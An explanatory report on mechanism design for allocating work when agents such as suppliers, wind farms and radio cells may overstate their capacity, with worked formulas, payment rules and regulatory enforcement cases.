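# How to stop agents from overstating their capacity when work is allocated under uncertainty

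## The allocation problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Organisations often assign work according to what the recipients say they can do, as when a manufacturer splits an order among suppliers, a grid operator schedules power stations, or a phone network attaches users to radio masts. In this report, the allocator is whoever assigns the work and sets the payment rule, and the agents are the parties that take the work on. An agent's capacity is the most work it can carry out in the period. The allocator seldom knows this figure, so it asks the agents, who answer with their own earnings in mind. Some agents have a reason to overstate their capacity, because a higher figure can bring them a larger share of the work. If the allocator discovers an overstatement, it does so only after it has committed the work.

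Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies rules for self-interested parties with private information, has a standard way to deal with agents who lie about their costs. Lies about capacity are harder to deal with because they can lead to a plan that nobody is able to carry out, rather than one that is just more expensive than necessary.

### Three examples

Suppose a buyer needs 150 units of a good. Supplier A can make up to 100 at a cost of 1 each, supplier B up to 50 at 2 each, and supplier C up to 130 at 3 each. These numbers come from *Mechanisms for Hostile Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Prashanth, Prasad and colleagues, 2013). The cheapest plan takes 100 units from A and 50 from B. If A reports a capacity of 125 instead of 100, the buyer orders 125 from A and only 25 from B. A delivers only 100, so the buyer receives 125 units in all. The shortfall, which is the amount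 assigned to an agent minus the amount it delivers, is 25.

For every half hour, the operators of British wind farms notify the grid operator, NESO, of the output they expect. Under the rule quoted in NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026), this figure must be their "best estimate". On very windy days the transmission lines cannot carry all the power, so NESO pays some farms to turn down and measures the reduction from the notified figure. A farm that would have generated 100 megawatt-hours but notified 120 is therefore paid for 20 that it was never going to produce. According to Bloomberg's *Why Wind Farms Are Getting Paid Millions to Turn Off* (2024), about a third of the wind farms in its analysis routinely overstated their output by at least 10 percent, at a cost to bill payers of more than £50 million over five years. The companies replied that they forecast as accurately as they can and that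 wind is hard to predict. This difficulty can explain the size of the errors but not their direction, since a forecaster who is merely bad should err low about as much as high.

In the third case, agents take on work before anyone can know their capacity. *Distributed User Association in Energy Harvesting Small Cell Networks* (Maghsudi and Hossain, 2015) studies small cells, which are low-power, short-range radio stations, that run on energy harvested from their surroundings. The cells take on users during the harvest and start transmitting once they know how much energy they have collected. Suppose a cell has claimed eight users who each need 2 units of power, and the harvest supports 10 units. The cell can serve only five of them. Its payoff is the total data rate of the users it serves, and it is not penalised for the other three, so it does best to claim as many users as it can. Maghsudi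 and Hossain conclude that some mechanism has to stop the cells from overestimating their energy.

### Who bears the harm

An agent that overstates its capacity may lose nothing by doing so. In the radio network, the three users without service bear the loss. In the supplier case, the buyer bears it, because it has to find 25 units late. If B still has its idle capacity, those units cost 2 each to make, as they would have from the start. If B has taken on another job, the buyer must turn to C, where they cost 3 each, or 75 in total instead of 50.

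B also loses, because A's claim took half of B's order and A then left that work undone. Dash, Vytelingum and colleagues (2007) describe a more harmful case in *Market-Based Task Allocation Mechanisms for Limited-Capacity Suppliers*. A buyer wants 200 units, and a supplier able to make 175 should get no order because two rivals can together do the job more cheaply. By claiming it can make 200, the supplier takes the whole order from both rivals and leaves 25 units unmade. Prashanth and colleagues call an agent hostile if it counts work taken from a rival as a gain. Such an agent may overstate its capacity even at some loss to itself.

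Rivals can also lose money without losing an order. In 2019 an American company named Ketchup Caddy began selling emergency power reductions to MISO, a regional grid operator. In such a sale, large electricity users stand ready to cut their consumption when the grid is in trouble. According to *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), a decision by the federal energy regulator FERC, these users had never agreed to anything. The company sold 211 megawatts of reductions in its first auction and 372 in its third. Fictitious supply lowers the price that genuine suppliers receive, and FERC's staff estimated the resulting losses at $17.6 million, as the trade publication Utility Dive reported. MISO also could not have relied on any of these reductions in an emergency.

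### The order of events

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, describe a sequence of four steps that fits these cases with one addition. The agent learns what it can about itself and makes a report, the allocator assigns the work and sets a contract, the agent attempts the work, and the allocator pays according to the result. Where capacity is random, a fifth step comes between assignment and delivery, when the actual capacity is determined, for example by how much wind blows or how much energy comes in. Each remedy for overstating capacity acts at one of these five steps.

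| Event | What happens | What the allocator can do here |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Each agent states a capacity | Choose which figure to ask for; test or audit the claim |
| Assignment | The allocator divides the work | Make an agent's share depend less on its own report |
| Capacity realised | Weather, energy or breakdowns settle what each agent can do | Let the assignment vary with the outcome, under claims that the agents bought beforehand |
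| Delivery | Each agent does the work it can | Measure what arrives |
| Payment | Money changes hands | Pay for delivered work; charge for a shortfall |

The allocator has to announce its rule before the first report, because agents consider the payment when choosing what to report. It also has to be able to delay payment. Auctions usually settle assignment and payment together, but Dash and colleagues separate them because nobody can tell whether a supplier exaggerated until it has tried to fill its order. Prashanth and colleagues also withhold payment until production ends. An allocator that must pay when it assigns the work, and cannot reclaim the money, has only the remedies at the top of the table.

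### What an agent knows about its own capacity

"True capacity" has a plain meaning when capacity is fixed and the agent knows it. Supplier A can make 100 units, so a report of 125 is false.

A wind farm operator can't report a certain figure for tomorrow's output, because the output is random and the operator knows at best its distribution. If every output between 50 and 150 megawatt-hours is equally likely, 100 is the median, which output will fall below half the time, and 60 is the 10 percent quantile, which it will fall below one time in ten. An operator could honestly report either figure, so the allocator must specify which statistic it wants before it can tell whether a report is overstated.

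When capacity is random, a single bad night also proves very little. A farm that reported its median of 100 and produced 70 may have been truthful, and it takes a long record to separate bias from bad luck. NESO therefore adds up each unit's signed errors over a month, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel and persistent bias remains. By NESO's figures, the mean net error of wind units fell from 6.95 percent in 2023 to 3.36 percent in 2025. More than half of that fall came by 2024, before NESO began formal monitoring in March 2025, so the monitoring cannot explain all of it.

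An agent may also not know its own capacity. Maghsudi and Hossain assume nothing about the distribution of the harvested energy, and each cell assigns its own probabilities to the possible levels. Such an agent can report only a belief about its capacity, not the capacity itself or a true statistic of it. If the belief is too optimistic, the agent overstates its capacity without lying, and a rule that rewards sincere reports will still collect inaccurate ones.

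### What the allocator sees afterwards

Suppose an agent always does as much of its assigned work as it can. Then

delivery = the smaller of assignment and capacity.

If supplier A gets an order for 80 units, it delivers 80 whether it reported a capacity of 100 or 1,000. Only an order above 100 exposes the false report, and that order also reveals the exact capacity. Dash and colleagues add to their example a supplier that can make 150 units and claims 400, but whose costs are so high that it gets no work either way. Nobody learns that it exaggerated, and Dash and colleagues see no need to punish it because the claim changed nothing. If agents can hold back on purpose, the formula fails, and delivery shows only that capacity was at least the amount delivered. Porter and colleagues leave deliberate failure out of their formal model. Dash and colleagues instead argue that, under their payment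 scheme, a supplier that has fallen short still earns more by producing all it can.

How much the allocator learns varies a good deal between settings, and at worst it learns nothing. MISO paid Ketchup Caddy for being available, and its rules at the time accepted a "mock test" in place of a real reduction in consumption. For this test, the company supplied graphs of its supposed customers' past consumption. The weekly payments ran from June 2019 to October 2021, and the regulator's investigation began with an anonymous tip.

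In the model of Porter and colleagues, the allocator observes only whether each task is completed, and each agent privately knows its cost and its probability of success. This suits a task that is worthless when half done. For an order of 125 units, it ignores how much was delivered, because 124 units and none at all both count as failure. Dash and colleagues object that a payment based on this distinction gives an agent no reason to keep producing once it can no longer complete the order. Their own rule requires the allocator to observe the amount delivered.

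The allocator learns most when it sees an agent's full capacity, regardless of how much work it assigned. A wind farm that runs freely comes close to this case, because its meter records everything the wind allowed. But when NESO tells the farm to turn down, the meter records only the reduced output, and the allocator cannot see how much the farm could have produced. The farm's notified figure therefore determines the payment in exactly the half hours when meter readings cannot be used to check it. Market participants told NESO that frequent turn-downs were masking some farms' errors, and NESO's 2026 guidance excludes these periods from the accuracy calculation.

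### Truthful reports, participation and the VCG payment

To compare rules, we assume that an agent cares about its expected profit, the payment minus the cost of the work, and is indifferent to risk. U(r, s) is the agent's expected profit when it reports r and the others report s, and t is its true cost and capacity.

A rule is incentive compatible if no agent gains by reporting falsely, given a stated assumption about what the others do:

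average of U(t, s) ≥ average of U(r, s), for every report r,

where the average runs over the reports s that the agent expects from the others. In the Bayesian version, which *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015) defines, the agent expects the others to be truthful and averages over what their true costs and capacities might be. A more demanding version, called ex post, requires truth to be best for every set of true costs and capacities the others might have, still provided that they report them honestly.

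The strongest requirement drops all assumptions about the others. A truthful report is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents report:

U(t, s) ≥ U(r, s), for every r and every s.

Porter and colleagues give an example of a natural rule that falls short of this. An allocator has one task, which costs the agents nothing to attempt. It picks the agent that reports the highest probability of success and pays it a fixed sum, say 100, if the task succeeds. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success earns nothing if it reports honestly and loses to an honest rival with a 90 percent chance, but if it claims to be certain, it wins the task and has an expected payment of 60. Every agent has the same reason to claim certainty, so the reports become useless.

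Agents can also gain by understating their capacity. *Profit Maximizing Prior-free Multi-unit Procurement Auctions with Capacitated Sellers* (2015) assumes that sellers won't overstate, because a seller who fails to deliver will suffer a huge penalty, though this threat works only against sellers able to pay it. In the paper's example, the buyer buys 200 units, starting with the cheapest of four sellers, whose unit costs are 6, 8, 10 and 12. It pays every seller it uses the unit cost of the cheapest seller left without an order. The first two sellers can make 100 units each, so with honest reports the price is 10 and the second seller earns 2 on each of 100 units, or 200. If the second seller reports a capacity of 90 instead, the third seller has to supply the missing 10 units, the price rises to 12, and the second seller earns 4 on each of 90 units, or 360.

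The participation constraint requires that an honest agent expects to lose nothing by taking part:

U(t, s) ≥ 0.

Without a participation constraint, an allocator could stop all overstating with severe penalties but find that careful agents stay away. The constraint concerns expectations, as Porter and colleagues stress, so an honest agent may still lose money through its own bad luck. If an attempt costs 100, succeeds half the time and earns 300 on success, the agent expects to gain 50 but loses 100 whenever the attempt fails.

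The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, or VCG payment, is the standard way to make honest cost reports a dominant strategy. It gives an agent the amount by which its presence lowers the cost borne by the others:

VCG payment = lowest cost of the whole job without the agent − cost that the others bear when the agent takes part.

In the example of the buyer of 150 units, without supplier A, B would make 50 units at 2 each and C would make 100 at 3 each, for a total cost of 400. With A present and honest, the other suppliers' only cost is 100, for B's 50 units. A therefore receives the difference of 300, spends 100 on production and keeps 200. That profit equals the amount A saves overall, since the total cost falls from 400 to 200. A's profit is highest when the total cost is lowest, and the allocator needs A's true unit cost to find the cheapest plan. The participation constraint also holds, because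 adding an honest supplier never raises the minimum total cost. This all assumes that the suppliers can carry out the plan. The allocator calculates both terms of the formula from reports, and if it pays on that basis, a supplier that claims units it cannot make is paid for a saving that never happens.

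## Working out when overstating pays

Whether an agent gains by overstating its capacity depends on what it earns from the work it can do and what it loses on the work it can't do. We can write down both amounts and use them to find the agent's best report.

### The best report when capacity is random

Suppose an agent does not know its capacity K for the coming period but knows K's distribution function F, where F(r) is the probability that K is at most r. The agent reports a capacity of r, and the allocator assigns it r units. The agent earns v for each unit it serves, pays a charge p for each unit assigned to it, and pays a fine L for each assigned unit it fails to serve.

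Consider an agent that has claimed r units and is thinking of claiming one more. With probability 1 − F(r) it will be able to serve the extra unit, which brings in v − p. With probability F(r) it won't, and the unit costs it p + L. A higher claim pays as long as

(1 − F(r)) × (v − p) > F(r) × (p + L).

As r rises, the left side falls and the right side grows. The agent does best where they are equal, which gives

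F(r) = (v − p) / (v + L).

The best report is therefore a quantile of the agent's capacity, and the payment terms determine which one. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing the demand for them. In *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation*, Liu and Zhu (2022) show that the seller should order the quantile of demand whose level is the cost of ordering one too few, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many. For our agent, reporting one unit too few costs v − p, and reporting one too many costs p + L. Similarly, according to *Wind Energy* (2013), the best offer for a wind farm that sells its output in advance is a quantile of its forecast distribution, set by the unit costs it expects to pay for deviating from the offer.

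Let K be uniform between 0 and 10, so that F(r) = r/10, and let v = 10.

If there is no charge and no fine, the fraction is 10/10 and the agent claims 10 or any larger number, because units it can't serve cost it nothing. The small cells in the radio network are in this position.

With a fine of L = 10, the fraction is 10/20, so the agent claims 5. It expects to serve 3.75 units and fall short by 1.25, for a profit of 37.5 − 12.5 = 25. If it claimed 10 instead, it would expect to serve 5 units and fall short by 5, earning nothing on average.

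With a charge of p = 4 and no fine, the fraction is 6/10 and the agent claims 6. A charge of 5 would lower the claim to 5, just as the fine of 10 does, but the agent's expected profit would be 12.5 instead of 25, because the agent also pays the charge on the units it serves. An allocator that relies on charges is therefore more likely to drive honest agents away.

Whether a claim of 5 or 6 is an overstatement depends on which statistic the allocator requested. If it asked for the median, 5 is accurate and 6 is too high. If it asked for the 10 percent quantile, which is 1, both are far too high. In general, the agent overstates when (v − p)/(v + L) is greater than the probability level of the requested quantile.

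The formula gives the amount of work the agent wants. The agent reports this amount only because the allocator assigns exactly what the agent claims. If the allocator routinely halved claims, an agent that wanted 5 units would report 10.

### Pay for units that the agent may never serve

Now suppose that the allocator drops the charge and pays the agent w for each unit assigned, whether the agent serves it or not. The best report becomes

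F(r) = (v + w) / (v + L).

With v = 10, L = 10 and w = 4, the agent claims 7. Once w is at least L, the fraction is at least 1 and the claim has no upper limit. The agent can never serve more than 10 units, but each unit it claims beyond 10 brings in w and costs L. If w is 12, the expected profit is 120 for a claim of 10 and 2,100 for a claim of 1,000, although the expected work done is 5 units in both cases.

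Electricity capacity markets pay this way, for a commitment to provide power or reduce consumption later. Over 11 years, American Efficient sold more than 20 gigawatts of supposed energy savings and received about $500 million, mostly from PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in the eastern United States. The company bought sales data from retailers and claimed credit for the electricity that the products would save. For one refrigerator priced at $10,619, it paid the retailer 15 cents. It had no contract with the customer and, FERC found, did nothing to bring about the purchase. Its cost per unit was close to zero, and for years it paid no fine. In April 2026 FERC ordered it to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty.

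Ketchup Caddy, which sold fictitious power reductions, faced similar terms. Its sales rose from one auction to the next, according to Utility Dive.

### What makes agents overstate

An agent is likely to overstate its capacity if it benefits from being assigned work, apart from any benefit of completing it. The clearest example is the payment w, but an order can also help a young firm borrow money or win its next customer. For British wind farms, this payment depends on chance. An extra megawatt-hour in a farm's notified output earns money only when NESO turns the farm down, so w is roughly the turn-down payment multiplied by the probability of a turn-down.

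Overstating also pays when the expected fine for falling short is small. If the allocator detects one shortfall in four and fines it 20 per unit, L is only 5. FERC's list of enforcement cases includes a 2023 settlement with two AES companies that ran power plants in California. FERC's staff concluded that the stated capacity of eight of their twelve generating units was inaccurate from June 2018 to May 2020, because the units consistently failed to reach it. The companies neither admitted nor denied a violation, but they returned $2.97 million and paid a penalty of $3.03 million. If they had earned about $2.97 million from the inaccurate figures, the same overstatement would look profitable to any owner who thought the chance of being caught was below one half.

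The agent may also overstate because the loss falls on others. Suppose each unit of shortfall costs the users 10 and the agent pays no fine. By raising its claim from 5 to 10, the agent increases its expected earnings from 37.5 to 50. The users' expected loss rises from 12.5 to 50, an increase three times as large as the agent's gain. A fine of 10 per unit of shortfall would make the agent take the whole loss into account.

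A hostile supplier, which counts a competitor's lost order as a gain, has a further motive to overstate. The value it places on taking a unit away from the competitor enters the formula in the same way as w. With a fine of 10, a value of 4 per unit would raise its claim from 5 to 7.

Agents without ill will can also push each other's claims up when there is too little work to go round. Suppose an allocator divides 12 units of work between two suppliers in proportion to their reports, and each can make 8 units. If both are honest, each gets 6. If supplier A reports 16, it gets 8 and leaves B with 4. B can get 8 by reporting 32, to which A's best reply is 64, and so on without end. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, Lariviere and Cachon (1999) study the same contest among retailers who order from a supplier with limited stock. They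 find that proportional allocation may have no equilibrium, in which case a retailer can justify any order above what it wants. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* shows that a broad class of allocation rules leads retailers to order more than they need.

### How risk aversion lowers the claim

So far the agent has cared only about its average profit. A cautious agent gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a common way to model this is to assume that it maximises its average profit over the worst share h of outcomes, for example the worst half. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, give the newsvendor's best order under this criterion. In our notation it is

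F(r) = h × (v − p) / (v + L).

In the uniform example with v = 10, L = 10 and h = 1/2, the claim falls from 5 to 2.5. In the worst half of outcomes, capacity lies between 0 and 5, so the agent behaves as if these were the only possible levels and claims their median. Its expected profit over all outcomes drops from 25 to 18.75, but its average profit over the worst half rises from 0 to 12.5.

Risk aversion does not help the allocator if there is no charge or fine for excess claims. An agent that claims 10 then never earns less than it would with a smaller claim, whatever its capacity turns out to be, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to claim less. The same is true when w is at least L.

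If the allocator also charges 10 for each unit of capacity that the agent had but did not claim, the risk-neutral agent claims about 6.7 and the agent that looks only at the worst half claims 5. Liu and Zhu give the longer formula for this case. Caution can even raise the claim when the agent does not know the distribution of its capacity. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds that a more risk-averse decision maker may order more under such uncertainty if ordering is cheap relative to the selling price. A low p has the same effect on an agent that claims work.

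Most agents have to estimate the distribution from past periods, which makes their claims noisy. In the uniform example, an agent that estimates its median as the middle value of its last 19 periods will typically miss by about 1 unit, or by about half a unit with 99 periods. Besbes and Rieger show that these errors are an extra source of risk for a risk-averse decision maker, which it can reduce by averaging several neighbouring observations instead of using a single one. Because of this noise, a single claim of 6 where the median is 5 gives the allocator only weak evidence of exaggeration, while an average claim of 6 across many similar agents is much stronger evidence.

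### When agents understate instead

An agent has reason to understate if a high report today brings it a higher quota tomorrow. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is Soviet factories, where planners raised the targets of plants that did well. Suppose each unit claimed now leads to extra obligations that reduce the agent's payoff by 4. This acts like a charge of 4 per unit, except that the allocator doesn't collect it. With v = 10 and L = 10, the agent claims 3 instead of 5, so an allocator that asked for the median will plan with too little capacity.

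Agents also understate their capacity when scarcity raises the price, as the seller in the previous section did when it hid ten units. Dash and colleagues point out that the VCG payment removes this motive, because a supplier that hides useful capacity reduces its own contribution and is paid for less.

Lastly, the work may be a burden. If v is lower than p, the agent loses money on every assigned unit, even those it serves, so its best claim is zero. Dash and colleagues mention file-sharing networks, whose members understate their resources to avoid being asked to contribute. A power plant that has already been paid for being available can be in this position if running costs more than the energy will earn. In 2021 Algonquin Power Windsor Locks paid a penalty of $1 million and returned $1.1 million after FERC's staff concluded that it had failed to offer power it was obliged to offer in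 New England. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

Heavy fines have a similar effect on agents that do want the work. With a fine of 30 and no charge, the agent in the uniform example claims only 2.5. Dash and colleagues similarly prove that as their own penalty grows, suppliers with uncertain capacity move towards amounts they are nearly sure to deliver. They accept that the allocator then leaves some cheap capacity unused, and recommend a high penalty only where meeting demand is critical.

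### Predicting the bias from the payoffs

To predict which way an agent will lean, the allocator has to estimate two amounts. One is the agent's gain from an additional assigned unit that it can serve, and the other is its loss from an additional unit that it can't. The best report satisfies

F(r) = gain / (gain + loss),

as long as both are positive. If the loss is zero or negative, the claim has no upper limit. If the gain is zero or negative while the loss is positive, the agent claims nothing. The table applies this to an agent with v = 10 and capacity uniform between 0 and 10, from which the allocator has requested the median, 5.

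| Terms for the agent | Gain from a unit it can serve | Loss from a unit it cannot serve | Best claim | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge or fine | 10 | 0 | 10 or more | Overstates |
| Charge of 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Overstates |
| Fine of 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | None |
| Fine of 10, pay of 4 per assigned unit | 14 | 6 | 7 | Overstates |
| Fine of 10, pay of 12 per assigned unit | 22 | −2 | No limit | Overstates |
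| Fine of 10, later burden of 4 per claimed unit | 6 | 14 | 3 | Understates |
| Fine of 30 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | Understates |
| Charge of 12 | −2 | 12 | 0 | Understates |

If the allocator has asked for a median, it only needs to know whether v or the fine is larger to tell whether an agent will overstate or understate. This is useful because the allocator will rarely know v exactly. If the fine is 10 and v is somewhere between 5 and 20, the claim could be anything from 3.3 to 6.7. The allocator can then rule out gross exaggeration but can't tell whether a given agent is overstating or understating.

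### Agents who overstate their need

People who ask for scarce goods can also gain by exaggerating. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and had to rely on what health facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) models this problem.

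In their model, a planner with a limited stock visits several agents in turn. Each agent knows its own demand d, and the planner knows only the distribution that d comes from. At each visit, the planner announces how the allocation will depend on the report, the agent reports a demand, and the planner hands over an amount x that it can't take back. No money changes hands. The agent's utility is

min(x, d) − α × max(x − d, 0),

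where α is the cost to the agent of each unit beyond its demand. The planner cares about fairness, which it measures by the share of each agent's demand that it meets, and it tries to keep the lowest of these shares high.

Salamat and colleagues prove that every incentive compatible rule without randomisation works like a menu. The planner fixes a set of possible amounts, and each agent receives the one that suits it best. If the menu contains only 0.2 and 0.6 and α is 1, agents that need less than 0.4 get 0.2 and those that need more get 0.6. No agent can gain by lying, because a lie can only move it to an amount it likes less. A simple menu offers every amount up to a cap, so agents get what they ask for up to that cap. With two agents, a cap is the best rule if α is small enough. When excess hurts the agents a lot, a menu with a gap can be better. In one example with α = 10, it raises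 the planner's objective from 0.35 to 0.37.

They also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents to see what happens if a planner uses the rule that would be best for honest agents and the agents exploit it. The average loss was greatest when resources were moderately scarce, at 36.4 percent when the stock covered 40 percent of expected demand and 34.0 percent when it covered 60 percent. Agents gain little from lying when the stock is very small, because the rule gives little even to those that report high demand, or when it is large, because everyone gets enough. The best incentive-compatible rule recovered only part of the loss. With α = 0.1, it improved on the exploited rule by 12 percent on average when demand varied least and by 8 percent when demand varied most.

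The menu result also applies to capacity. An agent with a fixed, known capacity that earns 1 per unit served and pays a fine of α per unit of shortfall has the utility function above, with its capacity replacing d. Such an agent never wants more work than it can do, so it overstates only if the allocator would otherwise give it less, as in the contest between the two suppliers. When capacity is random, the agent still picks its favourite amount from the menu, but its choice depends on the quantile it wants to claim, and the switching points change.

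The effect of scarcity probably carries over too, with work in place of the stock. If there is more work than the agents can do, each gets as much as it can handle without exaggerating. If there is very little, agents gain little from large claims under a rule that limits every agent's share. The percentages do not carry over, because they measure fairness between recipients, while an allocator of tasks usually wants to get the work done at low cost.

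The source of the penalty also differs. A hospital with too many masks has to store them, so excess is costly even if the planner imposes no penalty. A radio cell with too many users bears no such cost unless the allocator fines it. But a task allocator can often observe a shortfall and charge for it, whereas the planner in the model never learns what an agent really needed.

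## Checking what can be enforced from reports alone

Hospitals report honestly under the planner's menu only because surplus masks are a burden to them. If extra masks were no burden, the menu would fail, and so would any other rule based on reports alone, for the same reason.

### The basic limit

Let U(r) be the profit that an agent expects from reporting r, and suppose that U(r) does not depend on the agent's true capacity. An agent with a capacity of 50 strictly prefers the truth to a claim of 100 only if

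U(50) > U(100).

An agent with a capacity of 100 strictly prefers the truth to a claim of 50 only if

U(100) > U(50).

The two conditions cannot both hold, and the same is true for any other pair of capacities. The report with the highest U is the best report for every agent. Changing the payment formula doesn't help, because it changes U for all agents in the same way.

Suppose a call centre earns 1 for each call the allocator routes to it, pays its staff fixed salaries, and loses nothing when a call goes unanswered. Its profit then depends only on the number of calls it gets, so it reports whatever capacity brings in the most. The allocator could instead pay a flat 100 whatever the centre reports. The centre would then earn the same whether or not it reported honestly, and a slight private advantage from looking busy would be enough to make it misreport.

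To avoid this problem, the allocator needs the same report to be worth more to an agent with a large capacity than to one with a small capacity. It can create that difference by paying after delivery or by inspecting the agent, which later sections cover. Sometimes the agent's own situation creates the difference, and the allocator needs neither.

### When overload hurts the agent

Some agents suffer if they take on too much work, as when a machine burns out. In the standard model of this case, each agent has a private unit cost t and a private capacity c. If it gets w units of work, its profit is

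payment − t × w, if w ≤ c,

and if w is greater than c, it suffers a loss that no payment can make up for. The allocator doesn't have to observe the overload, since the agent will avoid it anyway.

Such an agent may still overstate to get more of the work it can do, as in the earlier contest over 12 units, so whether honesty is possible depends on how the allocator divides the work. Write w(t, c) for the amount that an agent gets when it reports t and c and the other reports stay fixed. Payments that make honest reports a dominant strategy exist if and only if the assignment rule satisfies one condition:

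if t < t′ and w(t′, c′) ≤ c, then w(t, c) ≥ w(t′, c′).

An agent must get at least as much work at a lower unit cost as it would at a higher one, provided it has the capacity for that work.

The contest over 12 units shows why the condition is necessary. With a unit cost of 1 and a capacity of 8, the supplier gets 6 units and a payment P. With a unit cost of 2 and a capacity of 16, it would get 8 units and a payment P′. The smaller supplier must not gain by posing as the larger one, so P − 6 ≥ P′ − 8, which means that P′ can exceed P by at most 2. The larger supplier must not gain by posing as the smaller one, so P′ − 16 ≥ P − 12, which means that P′ must exceed P by at least 4, and no pair of payments can meet both requirements.

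When the condition holds, the following payment works, as long as it is finite:

P(t, c) = t × w(t, c) + the sum of w(x, c) over all unit costs x above t,

where the sum is an integral. Take supplier A from the first section, which can make 100 units at a cost of 1 each. With its rivals' reports fixed, A gets 100 units at any unit cost below 3 and nothing above that. The payment is 100 + 100 × 2 = 300, which is the VCG payment. If A claims a capacity of 125, it gets an order for 125 units and a payment of 350. An agent that overload would ruin won't do this. But a supplier that simply delivers 100 units and stops spends 100 and keeps 250, compared with 200 if it is honest. The lie pays unless the 25 excess units do A more than 50 worth of harm. For many suppliers an order they can't fill is an embarrassment at worst, and the model does not fit them.

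Choosing the plan with the lowest total cost meets the condition. So does minimising the makespan, the time at which the last agent finishes, as long as the allocator breaks ties by a fixed order of schedules. If an agent becomes faster and still has room for its old share, the old schedule remains possible, and every schedule that gives the agent less was already possible, so the allocator has no reason to switch to one that gives it less.

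Quick approximate methods can violate the condition by letting an agent get more work when it reports a higher cost. Suppose there are jobs of size 5, 3 and 3 and two agents with a capacity of 6 each. A natural shortcut is to give the cheaper agent the largest jobs that fit, then do the same for the other agent. The cheaper agent gets the job of size 5, and the more expensive one gets both jobs of size 3, which is more work in total. If capacities were unlimited, the shortcut would be safe because the cheaper agent would get every job. Only some of the known approximation methods for scheduling still work when capacities are private.

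Requiring truthful reports can lengthen schedules even when no capacities are private. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with n machines, a random choice among truthful rules cannot guarantee a makespan below about n/12 times the optimum. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) shows that if honesty only has to be each machine's best choice on average over the rule's random choices, the best guarantee is exactly (n + 1)/2 times the optimum for seven or more machines. Both results concern private processing times rather than private capacities, so they leave open how much private capacities add to the loss.

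### When exaggeration is costly to produce

Overstating capacity can cost money. For example, firms that bid for public contracts sometimes set up shell companies to create capacity on paper, and this costs more the further a firm's real capacity is from the capacity it wants to show. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) analyses agents who face such costs.

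In the model, the allocator hands out identical items, such as contracts, and each agent can win at most one, which it values at 1. Each agent sends a signal, which equals its true type unless it makes an effort to change it. We can take the type to be the agent's capacity. Raising the signal lowers the agent's utility by η per unit, while lowering the signal has no effect on utility. The allocator wants the items to go to the agents with the highest types, but it also gives some weight to the agents' own utility, so it counts effort to inflate signals as a loss.

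Suppose there are very many agents with capacities spread evenly between 0 and 10, there are contracts worth 1 each for half of them, and η is 0.5. If the highest signals win, a cutoff of 5 would not hold, because an agent with a capacity of 4.9 could reach it by spending only 0.05, and others just below 5 could do the same. The cutoff rises to 7, where an agent with a capacity of 5 has to spend the entire value of the contract to win it. Everyone between 5 and 7 inflates their signal to 7. The contracts still go to the half of the agents with the highest capacities, but a fifth of the contracts' total value is spent on inflating signals.

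The allocator can avoid the loss by using a lottery for the middle of the range. Agents with signals below 4 get no contract, those above 6 always get one, and between 4 and 6 the chance of winning rises steadily from 0 to 1. Inflating a signal by one unit then raises the chance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody gains by inflating. The average capacity of the winners falls only from 7.5 to about 7.47, because the lottery replaces some winners with agents of nearly the same capacity. Agents just above the middle also gain, since one with a capacity of 6.5, for example, no longer has to spend 0.25 to reach 7.

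Li and Qiu prove that in large markets of this kind, the optimal rule always includes such a lottery around the cutoff, provided the allocator puts some weight on both aims. They also find that for any range of types, the allocator should either remove the incentive to inflate completely or let the highest signal win and accept the resulting effort. If there is only one contract for a large number of agents, the lottery belongs near the top of the range, among agents who are almost equally good. Although this lottery covers only a tiny range of types, using winner-takes-all instead lowers the allocator's payoff by a factor that does not shrink as the number of agents grows.

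The remedy weakens as faking gets cheaper. If η is 0.05 instead of 0.5, a rule that removes all inflation can raise the chance of winning only from 25 percent for the smallest agent to 75 percent for the largest. For American Efficient, the seller of supposed energy savings, faking cost almost nothing. The model also assumes that a winner with slightly less capacity is only slightly worse. If a contract requires 5 units, an agent with a capacity of 4.5 will fall short, so the lottery does more harm than the small drop in the average suggests.

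### When capacities move together

Two neighbouring wind farms share much of their weather, so each can infer something about the other's capacity from its own. The basic limit depends on the assumption that a given report has the same expected profit whatever the farm's capacity. This assumption fails if the payment also depends on the neighbour's report, because farms with different capacities expect different reports from the neighbour.

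Suppose each farm has a capacity of either 50 or 100, with equal probability, and the two capacities match 80 percent of the time. A farm earns 24 more by claiming 100 than by claiming 50, whatever its true capacity. The allocator attaches a bet to every claim of 100. The farm wins 8 if its neighbour also claims 100, and it loses 32 if the neighbour claims 50. If the neighbour is honest, a farm that really has a capacity of 100 expects

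0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32 = 0,

and a farm with a capacity of 50 that claims 100 expects

0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 32 = −24.

An honest farm breaks even on the bet on average, while a farm that lies loses everything it gained by lying. If the bet were slightly larger, lying would result in a net loss.

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) develops this idea for the sale of a single object to bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. It identifies the conditions under which suitable lotteries give the seller the same expected payoff as if the seller had that information, so the bidders keep no profit from their private knowledge. The result suggests that private information hardly matters whenever it is correlated, which has made many economists suspicious of its assumptions.

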